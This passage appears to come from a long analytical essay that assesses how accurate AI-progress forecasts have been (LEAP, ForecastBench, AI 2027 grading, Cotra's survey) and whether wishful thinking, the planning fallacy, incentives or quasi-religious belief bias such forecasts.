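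The panel also forecast what share of its members will say in 2030 that progress was rapid. The institute first misreported this forecast as a probability, and it will be hard to interpret even after the deadline. The pseudonymous critic titotal argues in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that respondents probably misread the question, because it was long and complicated and did not remind them what they were estimating. The institute maintained that the problem did not affect its main findings.

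titotal suggests asking directly how likely each level of progress is, with separate questions that can be scored. That would distinguish what people believe about AI from what they believe about the panel. The criticism does not affect the forecasts of test scores and task length, which had numerical answers.

In February 2026 the institute called superforecasters the "most bullish" group on AI's ability to forecast. Their median date for AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a forecasting test, was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, replied in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that many who gave early dates thought the milestone would mean little, because the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, many questions concerned data-rich subjects such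 as weather and sport, and one of the many AI systems entered might pass by luck.

Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but its objection is fair. It does not change the dates, though, and even 2028 may prove too late a date. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. This does not show that the models beat superforecasters, and the claim of parity is disputed. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined questions taken from prediction markets, where entrants could see the market price. Of the entrants with enough results to test, 442 did worse than that price and none reliably beat it.

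### Forecasts that ran too fast

Company leaders have made many of the forecasts that came too early. The unsigned website behind AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 11 prominent predictions, five of them settled by September 2026. Four had failed:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, on radiologists becoming obsolete by 2021
- Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, on AI writing 90 per cent of code by 2025
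- Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025
- Elon Musk on AI becoming smarter than any human by the end of 2025

The only successful forecast on the site was that AI would win olympiad gold by 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance. The site chooses the "loudest" predictions, so their 20 per cent success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

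Todd accepts that company leaders were too optimistic, but "only a little". He says someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. "Only a little" is generous, since 18 months is three times as long as predicted. A delay of that length matters a great deal to a business planning for next year, but much less to someone asking whether AI will transform the economy within decades.

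Few of the fast forecasts included a probability. In one exception, recorded in *2025 in AI predictions*, Aidan McLau gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in 2025, but none did. The same list includes Victor Taelin, a programmer who was willing to bet a six-figure sum that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems as competently as he could, and his company did not have one by then.

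A forecast that proves too early can still be more accurate than a cautious one. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though mathematicians have yet to validate the result. If the result is correct, McLau's date was about nine months too early. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for solving a problem of this kind, which would be about 28 years too late. Todd had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

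Some forecasters grade their own predictions every year. Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital publishes his each autumn in the *State of AI Report*. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that Benaich judged two of his ten predictions from 2025 right, five partly right and three wrong. Benaich counted a prediction with several conditions as right only if it met them all. His latest list ends with "AGI 2027", but he does not define AGI, so even a strict grader will have trouble scoring that prediction.

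### The grading of AI 2027

*AI 2027* is probably the best-known forecast of fast AI progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, a research group, published it in April 2025. In their scenario, AI takes over all programming at a leading company in 2027 and becomes superintelligent (far more capable than people) later that year.

Lifland and Kokotajlo did not expect every detail of their scenario to come true. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland said that they wanted to make the scenario as plausible as they could while keeping it detailed, and that its timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Because the scenario has no stated probability, grading it can show whether its timing was biased but not whether it was overconfident.

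The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared 15 numerical predictions from the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened. For each one, the graders estimated the pace of progress as a percentage of the pace predicted. They averaged these estimates by category and concluded that progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. They judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule.

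| Measure | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Valuation of the leading company | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

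The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. If all count equally, the mean pace is 75 per cent and the median 84 per cent. The AI Futures Project rejected those averages because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which it thought less informative than what AI could do. This choice is reasonable, and although the project was grading its own forecast, it produced a less flattering result.

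The estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research is the shakiest. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's writers explained that it scored only 17 per cent mostly because they had since decided that they overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025. By late 2025, it was helping about as much as they had first thought it was at the start of the year. Readers also complained that nearly all the evidence was people's impressions of their own productivity, and the AI Futures Project agreed that it needed better estimates.

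The score for task length depends on whether the intended or the published forecast is used. The length of programming task that AI could complete grew at 104 per cent of the pace that the group's model had projected in April 2025. But the group had mistakenly published a graph showing a steeper path, and growth was only 66 per cent of the pace on that graph.

Todd, citing Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gives a later and higher estimate of the pace, at 70 to 90 per cent. He notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

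After an 11-week investigation, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In November the group concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that, if METR is right, AI is speeding up its own development five months ahead of the scenario.

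Even forecasters known for predicting fast progress had not expected this. The blogger Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Kokotajlo had given such a result about a 4 per cent chance. Zvi also reports, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

METR's estimate covers only one company, and not everyone accepts its explanation. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggesting that higher spending and other inputs account for much of the acceleration. If they are right, AI contributed less to it, and the scenario's most important claim is not as far ahead of schedule.

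The forecasts behind the scenario have changed repeatedly. The expected dates moved later during 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland's median for an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers moved from about 2030 to 2027. Good forecasters revise their views when they learn something, but a three-year change after one report suggests that these forecasts should have wide date ranges.

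### Cotra and the one-year survey

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, made a smaller set of predictions that are easier to score. On 13 December 2024 she recorded her forecasts for the end of 2025 in a public survey and later reviewed them on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated AI's scores on every test except FrontierMath, where the top score jumped from about 2 to 24 per cent a week after she made her forecast.

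Her revenue forecast was too low. She expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Musk's AI company, to reach a combined annualised revenue of about $17 billion, but they reached about $30.5 billion. Part of the error may have come from the survey, which gave a starting figure of about $4.5 billion when the true one was probably $6.4 billion. Applying the same growth to the higher figure would have given a forecast of about $24 billion, which is still too low.

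Cotra overestimated how well AI would do on tests and underestimated how well it would do commercially, which is the reverse of the error that critics usually attribute to AI forecasters. Despite sizeable errors in both directions, she came third of the 421 people in the survey.

Her forecasts for the end of 2026 will be a better test of her confidence. She listed five tasks she thought AI could probably do by then, such as organising a child's birthday party, and five it probably could not, such as organising a wedding for 100 guests. She expected four of the five forecasts in each group to be right. She also gave a 10 per cent chance that AI research would be almost fully automated, but a single outcome can hardly show whether that probability was right.

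The other participants did somewhat better on the tests. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results. These participants could also give a range they were 80 per cent sure contained the answer.

| What they forecast for 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is the human reference score) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
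| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Some of this accuracy was luck. The median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30 per cent too low before OpenAI announced the model behind the jump, and about 10 per cent too high afterwards. These errors nearly cancelled out, so the combined median was almost exactly right.

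### Direction and confidence

The tournament's participants and the expert panel underestimated how fast AI would progress, while Musk and Altman overestimated it. Respondents to the one-year survey came close on most tests, although they were an unusually optimistic group. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and most had heard about the survey through its organisers' newsletter or social media.

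The many forecasts that underestimated progress are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they share a cause. Todd says AI progress sped up after 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who made that judgement would have underestimated scores on many tests at once. If progress had slowed instead, the same forecasts might have looked too optimistic.

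The one-year survey gives the most direct evidence about forecasters' confidence. Participants were well calibrated about test scores a year ahead. Across the five tests, about 81 per cent of their ranges contained the result, almost exactly the share that should have. They were too sure about revenue and public concern, where only about 65 per cent of the ranges for the two questions combined contained the result. However, well under half of the participants gave ranges, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

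The tournament is less informative about confidence. Superforecasters gave the four AI results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts gave them 24.6 per cent. Because all four surprises were in the same direction, they cannot show whether the forecasters were overconfident in general or only underestimated the pace of AI progress. Either way, anyone who relied on their forecasts to rule out rapid progress would have been seriously misled.

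### From test scores to social change

Forecasters who predict AI's test scores accurately may not be as accurate about its effects on society. One reason is that tests consist mostly of tasks that a computer can mark, whereas real work is messier. Naam compares test-based estimates with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own researchers use AI. He finds that AI could handle, with 80 per cent success, real tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from test results were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, and those in the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 100 times as long.

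Part of this gap comes from how the times are measured. METR bases its figures on how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. Naam also adjusted OpenAI's figure to allow for vague instructions and faulty tools. But a factor of ten does not explain the whole gap, which he finds was widening in 2026.

Another reason, Epoch AI suggests, is that participants in its survey had less good data to extrapolate when forecasting real-world effects. Such effects also depend on people's decisions. For example, the survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models in four areas. The median forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for models acting on their own, and 30 per cent for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three, so these forecasts would have a Brier score of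 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50 per cent each time. It dropped the fourth area, persuasion, from its ratings, so that question had no answer.

We also can't use forecasters' accuracy over a few years to decide whom to believe about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how well the tournament's participants did on the 38 questions and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100.

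Many forecasters who badly underestimated how quickly AI would learn to solve hard problems in mathematics and programming have still been right about its economic effects so far. Todd says that he and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and it has not had one.

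## Do wishes and interests bend the forecasts?

Company leaders have made some AI forecasts that proved too early, and critics often attribute this to what the leaders want or have to sell. This criticism conflates four mechanisms. Wishful thinking makes an event seem more likely because the forecaster wants it. The planning fallacy leads people to underestimate how long their own projects will take. Deliberate exaggeration is claiming more than one believes, to attract money or attention. Self-selection can make a field's members more optimistic than outsiders without changing anyone's mind, if people who expect quick success are more likely to join.

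Each mechanism would leave a different pattern.

| Mechanism | Whose dates would be too early | What else we should see |
|---|---|---|
| Wishful thinking | People who want the technology | People who fear it give later dates |
| Planning fallacy | People forecasting their own projects | Outsiders do not share the error |
| Deliberate exaggeration | People with something to sell | Their private forecasts are later than their public ones |
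| Self-selection | People who chose to join the field or speak about it | They held the same views before they joined |

Wishes and interests can also lead people to predict that a technology will arrive later than it does. The owner of a coal-fired power station has reason to hope, and to tell investors, that solar power will stay expensive.

### How much do wishes matter?

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) reviewed many experiments and concluded that people reach the conclusions they want only when they can find reasonable-looking arguments for them. In one of her own experiments, men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, so heavy consumers' existing beliefs about caffeine probably did not cause the difference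 among women. That difference also disappeared when the article described the risks as mild.

In a similar experiment, readers with a reason to reject a study rated its methods weaker than other readers did, but still recognised which parts were strongest. A physicist who hopes for fusion power might likewise accept a favourable calculation quickly and search an unfavourable one for mistakes, while believing they are being objective.

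Most of this evidence concerns how people judge arguments, tests or themselves when nobody is going to prove them wrong. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, argue that wishes may distort forecasts less. People who know they will soon find out whether their prediction was right have a reason to restrain their hopes, and they may also want to avoid disappointment.

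People tend to predict the outcome they want. Before the American presidential election of 1932, 93 per cent of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, and 73 per cent of Herbert Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. Wishes may not have caused this pattern, because the two groups may have known different things about the candidates, and some voters may have backed the man they already expected to win. Krizan and Windschitl therefore reviewed only experiments in which researchers varied how desirable an outcome was and participants could not control it. They found 17 reports of such experiments.

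The first of these experiments, from 1951, used packs of cards. When one card in ten was a picture, almost half of the children expected to draw one if it would win them a point, and none expected to if it would lose them a point. Adults were less hopeful. In a repeat with students, 61 per cent expected to draw a marked card when it would win points and 48 per cent when it would lose them.

Krizan and Windschitl then pooled the results that they could compare, leaving out the children's as an extreme case.

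| What participants had to do | Samples | Participants | Effect of wanting the outcome (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the result of a game of chance | 12 | 841 | Odds of predicting it 2.26 times as high (1.89 to 2.71) |
| State a probability or their confidence in a game of chance | 9 | 286 | 0.01 standard deviations (−0.10 to 0.12) |
| State a probability for a contest or other realistic event | 5 | 409 | 0.20 standard deviations (0.08 to 0.31) |

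Wishes have a moderate effect on which outcome people predict. If 40 per cent of people predict an outcome that would cost them money, about 60 per cent would predict it if it would win them money. In the same kind of game, however, wishes had practically no effect on the probabilities people stated.

One explanation is that someone who knows that half the cards are marked can answer "50 per cent" when asked for the chance of drawing a marked one, but must guess when asked what the next card will be, and may guess the outcome she wants. Five experiments in *The desirability bias in predictions* (Windschitl, Smith and colleagues, 2010) support this account. Kunda suggests another explanation, that desire changes what people take a number to mean. Someone who wants an event may treat a 60 per cent chance as quite likely, while someone who dreads it may treat the same chance as only slightly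 likely.

Asking forecasters for probabilities instead of flat predictions may remove some wishful thinking. Forecasters cannot calculate the odds of fusion power as they could with a deck of cards, so the small effect in realistic settings is the most relevant of the three. The evidence for it is also the weakest. The five samples gave very different results, and Krizan and Windschitl left out two other studies, which found no significant effect, because their reports lacked the necessary figures. In a dart-throwing contest, people rated their own team's chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than their opponents did. In a trivia contest, people who would earn money if a team-mate won were too optimistic about easy subjects, such as fast food chains, and too pessimistic about hard ones, such as baroque music.

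Wishes could affect long-range technology forecasts more than any of these forecasts. Laboratory participants usually learn the same day whether they were right, whereas someone who forecasts a technology for 2050 may have retired by then. Forecasters can also find plenty of reasons for both hope and doubt about technology. Massey (2011) suggests that experience can help people tell likely events from unlikely ones without making them less optimistic, because new information also gives them new ways to justify what they prefer.

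Most of the experiments also offered something pleasant, such as a prize. Jan Engelmann, a neuroeconomist quoted by Neuroscience News, says earlier research found no clear evidence of wishful thinking but focused on good outcomes. Perhaps people deceive themselves more when they want to escape something bad. If so, people who hope technology will save them from death would be a good group to study.

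### The Maes–Garreau law

In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired* magazine, proposed that most of the favourable predictions people make about future technology fall near the latest date the predictor could expect to be alive. He named this the Maes–Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. Maes had collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers, and reported that each person's date matched the year they would turn 70. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, nobody kept her data, so other researchers cannot check the result.

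According to the law, each extra year of age should shorten the predicted wait by a year. If people expect to live to 80, a 30-year-old should predict a wait of about 50 years, and a 60-year-old a wait of about 20.

Armstrong and Sotala tested this on the 55 AI predictions in their collection for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy. Only 12 of the dates, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. In an earlier version of the analysis, published in *AI timeline predictions*, the figure was six out of 37, or 16 per cent.

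If the predicted dates had been spread evenly over the 30 years on either side of the predictors' expected deaths, about 17 per cent would have fallen in a ten-year window by chance. Twelve or more of the 55 would then fall in the window about one time in five, so the result is no sign of a cluster. The window also favoured the law because it included people who expected to die up to five years before AI arrived, and AI could not have saved them.

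AI Impacts used a different test on a later version of the same collection and found a correlation of −0.017 between a person's age and the predicted wait, so age was almost no help in predicting the forecast. If everyone had loosely followed the law, the correlation would have been about −0.4, assuming that predictors' ages had a standard deviation of 12 years and that their dates scattered around their expected deaths with a standard deviation of 25 years. With 55 predictions, sampling error could plausibly turn a true correlation of zero into anything between about −0.27 and 0.27, but it would rarely reduce a true correlation of −0.4 to nearly zero.

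The two tests make it very unlikely that most of these predictors predicted that AI would arrive at the end of their own lives. They cannot rule out that a minority did, because if one predictor in five followed the law and the rest ignored their age, the correlation in this example would be only about −0.1.

The tests also cannot detect a wish that affects everyone equally. If hope led every predictor to name a date ten years too early, the young and the old would be wrong by the same amount and the correlation would not change. It is unclear why a 30-year-old who longs for AI would choose a date 50 years away, when she would presumably prefer it next year. The law makes most sense for people who think the technology is far off and settle for the latest date that still helps them.

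AI Impacts adds that human-level AI would not save anyone's life by itself, whereas copying a mind into a computer might. So the law could hold for the predictions Maes collected but not for these predictions about AI. The collection may also be skewed towards people who think AI is near, since they are more likely to publish a date. If young people who expected a long wait kept quiet, the published predictions would show a weaker link with age than really existed.

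Armstrong and Sotala also discuss a more cynical explanation for the popularity of dates about twenty years away. Such a date lets a researcher take credit for working on something important without risking being proved wrong during her career. By this logic, a researcher of 60 could safely promise AI in ten years, while one of 35 would have to say thirty. This explanation, like the law, implies that older people should predict shorter waits, so the lack of a correlation also counts against it.

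AI Impacts proposes a better test of wishful thinking, which is to check whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how AI would affect the United States over the next 20 years, and when AI would complete software tasks that take an expert eight hours, with an 80 per cent success rate. The answers allow a rough comparison between groups.

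| Group | Expect AI's effect to be positive | Median date for eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 69.8% | 2028 |
| AI experts | 57.5% | 2030 |
| The public | 42.0% | 2037 |

The most hopeful group gave the earliest date and the least hopeful gave the latest. This fits wishful thinking, but three groups would line up this way by chance one time in six, and people who follow AI closely may have good reasons both to be hopeful and to expect it early. Comparing individuals within each group would be more informative. Wishful thinking is also a poor explanation for forecasters who expect AI soon and dread it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has some of the earliest dates and thinks that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

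### The planning fallacy

There is much better evidence that people underestimate how long their own work will take. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 university students with nearly finished theses when they would hand them in. The students' best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but those who finished during the study took 55.5 days on average. Only 30 per cent of the students met their estimate.

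The students' predictions were overconfident as well as too early. Buehler and colleagues also asked them when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. Nearly all of them should have finished by that date, but only 49 per cent did. The predictions were still informative, since students who expected to take longer generally did.

*Backward planning* reports that later research has found the same tendency in many personal, academic and work-related tasks. The tendency also affects professionals. In a 1970 study cited by Buehler and colleagues, engineers consistently underestimated how long it would take to overhaul power station equipment.

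Knowing about earlier delays is not enough to prevent new ones. In another of their experiments, students said they usually finished assignments a day before the deadline, then predicted they would finish the next one much earlier. The bias disappeared only when they also had to work out how their past experience applied to the new task. Even then, their estimates were no more accurate on average, because they were now too late as often as too early. Students who finished late tended to blame temporary causes specific to that task. ITER's builders could say the same about its cracked cooling pipes, and they would be right, but the next delay will probably have a different cause that also looks like a one-off.

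Outsiders do not share this optimism. Buehler and colleagues told 123 observers when a student expected to finish an assignment, and gave them the student's plans, past record or both. The students predicted 5.5 days on average and took 6.8, while the observers predicted 8.5. The observers overestimated the time needed, so they were no more accurate than the students. Recent AI forecasts look similar, in that some company leaders have predicted advances too early and panels of outsiders have predicted them too late, although that pattern could have other causes.

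The planning fallacy is an honest mistake, but some bad estimates are deliberate. In 1957 planners expected the Sydney Opera House to open in 1963 and cost $7 million. A smaller version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. Buehler and colleagues note that supporters of large public projects may deliberately understate time and cost to win political approval. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies such projects, calls the honest error optimism bias and the dishonest one strategic misrepresentation. He has argued that honest planners would have learned from decades of overruns, so continuing overruns point to deliberate understatement.

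That argument is weakened by the students, who failed to learn from their own delays even though they had no budget to win. Repeated errors could therefore be honest or dishonest. Better evidence of dishonesty would be a private estimate that differed from the public one, or a schedule that grew longer as soon as the government approved the money.

### Company leaders and their incentives

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that leaders of the top AI companies predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Most of the panel's 339 experts rejected such early dates. The panel's middle date for artificial general intelligence, if it comes this century, is 2050. The definitions differ, but that alone cannot explain a gap of more than 20 years.

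The leaders have a financial motive to predict early arrival. A company that needs billions of dollars for computers will find investors more easily if its product seems three years away than if it seems thirty years away. Sociologists of technology have described how a bold promise can attract money and staff, and how the people who accepted the money then have to keep defending the promise. Scientists who depend on research grants face a milder version of the same pressure.

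But all four mechanisms would produce this gap. The leaders want AI to succeed, they are forecasting their own projects, they sell the product, and some started AI companies because they already expected AI soon. Self-selection alone could explain most of the gap. Suppose a technology is 30 years away, and researchers' honest estimates are scattered around that figure with a standard deviation of ten years. If the most optimistic tenth start companies, the founders' average estimate will be about 12 years, even without any dishonesty or wishful thinking.

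Murphy and colleagues found only small differences, rarely statistically significant, between the forecasts of panel members who worked in industry and those of computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. This is evidence against a strong effect of working in the industry, even though many employees hold shares and all depend on their company's success. It doesn't rule out bias among company leaders, because employees who answer a survey have no investors to impress, and those who join such a panel may be more cautious than their colleagues.

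Some of the exaggeration also comes from people who repeat the leaders' claims. Murphy and colleagues write that leaders forecast AI that will cure all diseases and greatly speed up economic growth in the 2030s. The statements they cite are more guarded. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said that AI might help cure all disease "one day maybe". Dario Amodei of Anthropic called annual growth of 20 per cent in the developing world a "dream scenario" and perhaps a goal. Neither statement can be scored as a forecast, because neither gives both a date and a probability.

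The gap does not measure the leaders' bias, because the panel may be wrong too. Its members have already underestimated progress on several tests. Leaders also have some power to make their predictions come true. Krizan and Windschitl excluded such cases from their review because wanting an outcome can make it more likely. A runner who wants to win will train harder, and is right to rate her chances higher. An executive who can double spending on AI research has a similar reason to expect results sooner, but it probably doesn't justify expecting them twenty years sooner.

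Defenders of the leaders point out that some have called for slower development and withheld products at a cost to their companies. Giving up revenue is stronger evidence of sincerity than calling for a slowdown, which also advertises how powerful the technology is and could hold back competitors. But a leader can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and still be wrong about when it will arrive. Victor Taelin was presumably sincere, but wrong, when he offered to bet on his company's success in 2025.

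Sceptics have interests too. A professor who has argued for decades that a method cannot work would lose standing if it did, and some critics earn their living from books and talks that say the excitement will pass. Energy experts who feared ridicule for forecasting cheap solar power had a professional reason to be cautious. Dismissing forecasts because of the forecaster's motives would rule out most forecasts on both sides.

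A forecaster with a motive can still be right. A solar manufacturer that had promised in 2010 to cut costs by 80 per cent within ten years would have been right, even though it wanted to sell panels. But a motive makes a forecast less informative. Suppose that there is a 20 per cent chance of human-level AI within three years, and that an impartial expert would predict it in 90 per cent of the cases where it was coming and 10 per cent of those where it was not. Her prediction should raise the probability to 69 per cent. If an executive would also predict it in 90 per cent of the cases where it was coming, but in 60 per cent of those where it was not, his prediction should raise the probability only to 27 per cent.

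## Is belief in coming technological transformation religious?

Critics who call belief in technological transformation religious may mean that believers use religious language, that they form communities like religious ones, or that they hold their beliefs regardless of evidence. Only the last claim bears directly on the accuracy of forecasts, because someone who ignores evidence will not correct a bad forecast. Some popular books about AI closely resemble religious writing about the end of the world, but this is little evidence of whether AI forecasts are accurate, since someone who calls AI "godlike" may still be careful with probabilities.

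### The apocalyptic pattern

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has made the best-known case that belief in coming technological transformation resembles religious belief. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing: alienation from the present world, hope for a new, heavenly one, and the transformation of people so that they can live in it. He found all three in popular books on robotics and AI. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010) gives examples from the roboticist Hans Moravec and from Ray Kurzweil.

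| Element | Ancient apocalyptic writing | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Alienation | Evil forces make good people suffer | Bodies limit what people can learn, and then die; Moravec calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst part of death |
| A new world | God will soon defeat evil and establish a pure kingdom | Intelligent machines and human minds will live together in a virtual world |
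| New bodies | People will receive glorified, angelic bodies | People will copy their minds into machines; Kurzweil writes that in a virtual environment a virtual body "will do just fine" |

In the ancient texts, God's plan guarantees the outcome, while in the modern ones, evolution and ever-faster computing lead inevitably to the Singularity, the moment when machine intelligence rapidly overtakes human intelligence. Moravec and Kurzweil expect future minds to resurrect the dead by simulating them in enough detail. Kurzweil has called his work a "spiritual quest", and when the news agency AP (2025) asked whether AI was his religion, he eventually said yes.

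In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble argued that since the Middle Ages many Western thinkers have seen technology as a way to recover the perfection Adam lost, and he found the same hope behind spaceflight, genetic engineering and AI. Sherbert's *Transhumanism* (2024) likewise describes the movement to enhance people through technology as Christian ideology surviving in secular form. In *Il culto della singolarità* (2018), Campa places the Singularity in a long line of attempts to found a universal religion compatible with science.

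The pattern fits some writers better than others. The engineer Kevin Warwick, whom Geraci also discusses, expects people to add computers to their brains instead of leaving their bodies behind. Geraci and Robinson note that the scholar Noreen Herzfeld found that the promises of digital life conflict with most Christian ideas of transcendence.

Geraci uses Japan to argue that a society's religion affects how it receives new machines. Shinto priests often performed rituals for industrial robots when Japanese factories first introduced them. In Shinto, spiritual power can exist in objects as well as people, which may make robots easier to welcome.

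If Jewish and Christian ideas were the main reason people expect human-level AI soon, North American researchers should expect it sooner than Asian ones. But in AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who took theirs in North America. This counts against extending Geraci's argument to the surveys, though it does not refute him, because he was writing about popular books and not about researchers' dates.

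### Religious language online

In *Prompts and Prayers*, Cheres, Groza and colleagues (2026) looked for similar ideas among ordinary internet users. They use the word "GPTheology" for treating ChatGPT and similar systems as semi-divine oracles. They searched six Reddit forums, including ones about the Singularity, philosophy and Christianity, for phrases such as "AI god", "upload my mind" and "pray to AI". They collected top-ranked posts and up to ten comments on each, and had 2,051 texts after cleaning.

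A language model then extracted 7,857 short statements with a religious or spiritual meaning, and a clustering program merged similar ones into 29 trees of related ideas. Cheres and colleagues compared the results with the parts of a religion, matching the Singularity to the apocalypse, a prompt to a prayer, and the opaque workings of an AI model to the mysteries of faith. They found users who hoped for digital immortality, consulted ChatGPT like an oracle, or feared that AI would produce the Antichrist.

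The study confirms that some people discuss AI in religious terms, but it cannot show how many. The researchers searched for phrases such as "worship AI", so they were bound to find posts about worship. Their claim that the religious framing arose naturally from the discussions is therefore unconvincing. Another search phrase, "I ask AI for life advice", need not be religious. The researchers also told the language model to look for religious points, and it returned nearly four per text on average.

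Many of the posts were jokes or half-jokes. One user claimed to be polite to chatbots in order to be spared when the AI revolution came. The Christians who feared the Antichrist did not treat AI as their religion. To find out how common GPTheology is, researchers would need to compare a random sample of posts about AI with posts about another subject, such as football.

### Communities of believers

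A few people have tried to found an actual religion. In 2015 the engineer Anthony Levandowski started a church called Way of the Future to promote a "Godhead based on artificial intelligence", though it did not last long. Most groups that critics call religious reject the label.

The anthropologist Beth Singler attended a transhumanist conference in Britain whose speakers hoped that technology would end suffering and death. When she suggested that their search for an ultimate good sounded like religious talk about God, they strongly denied it. She also studied LessWrong, an online forum for people who want to reason better. In a 2016 survey of its members, 84 per cent of those who answered a question about religion held no religious views.

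In 2010 a LessWrong member suggested that a future superintelligent AI might punish everyone who knew it was possible but did not help create it. The idea, known as Roko's Basilisk, reportedly distressed some readers, and others compared it to the God they had learned to fear at Sunday school. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, Singler describes a tension between the open atheism of such communities and their return to religious stories.

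A close community can make its members' forecasts worse if people who disagree risk losing friends or work, but this can also happen in a university department or a political party. Outsiders can also easily misread what a group does. For example, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the forum LessWrong, banned discussion of Roko's Basilisk because, he said, the post about it had harmed some readers psychologically, but a critic could compare the ban to a church suppressing heresy.

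### Why origins do not settle truth

A belief with religious roots can still be true, because people sometimes reach the right conclusion for a bad reason. Geraci treats the accuracy of the predictions as a separate question. He thinks the promises matter "whether or not they are plausible", since they affect what the public will accept and what governments will fund.

His three elements also fit some predictions that came true. In 1801 Edward Jenner, the pioneer of vaccination, predicted that it would wipe out smallpox, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. A critic in 1801 could have pointed out that Jenner described a world full of suffering, promised a better one, and proposed to change people's bodies so that they could live in it. Fears about real weapons are just as easy to describe in religious terms. People who warn of nuclear war foretell a catastrophe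 and urge humanity to change its ways.

Geraci could fairly reply that Jenner never promised immortality or the return of the dead, but requiring such promises narrows the charge. The three elements fit almost any large hope unless we apply them strictly, and then they fit Moravec and Kurzweil but not people who merely predict that machines will do most jobs. Predictors' ages also show no link to the dates they predict, which suggests that hope of personal immortality does not drive most AI forecasts.

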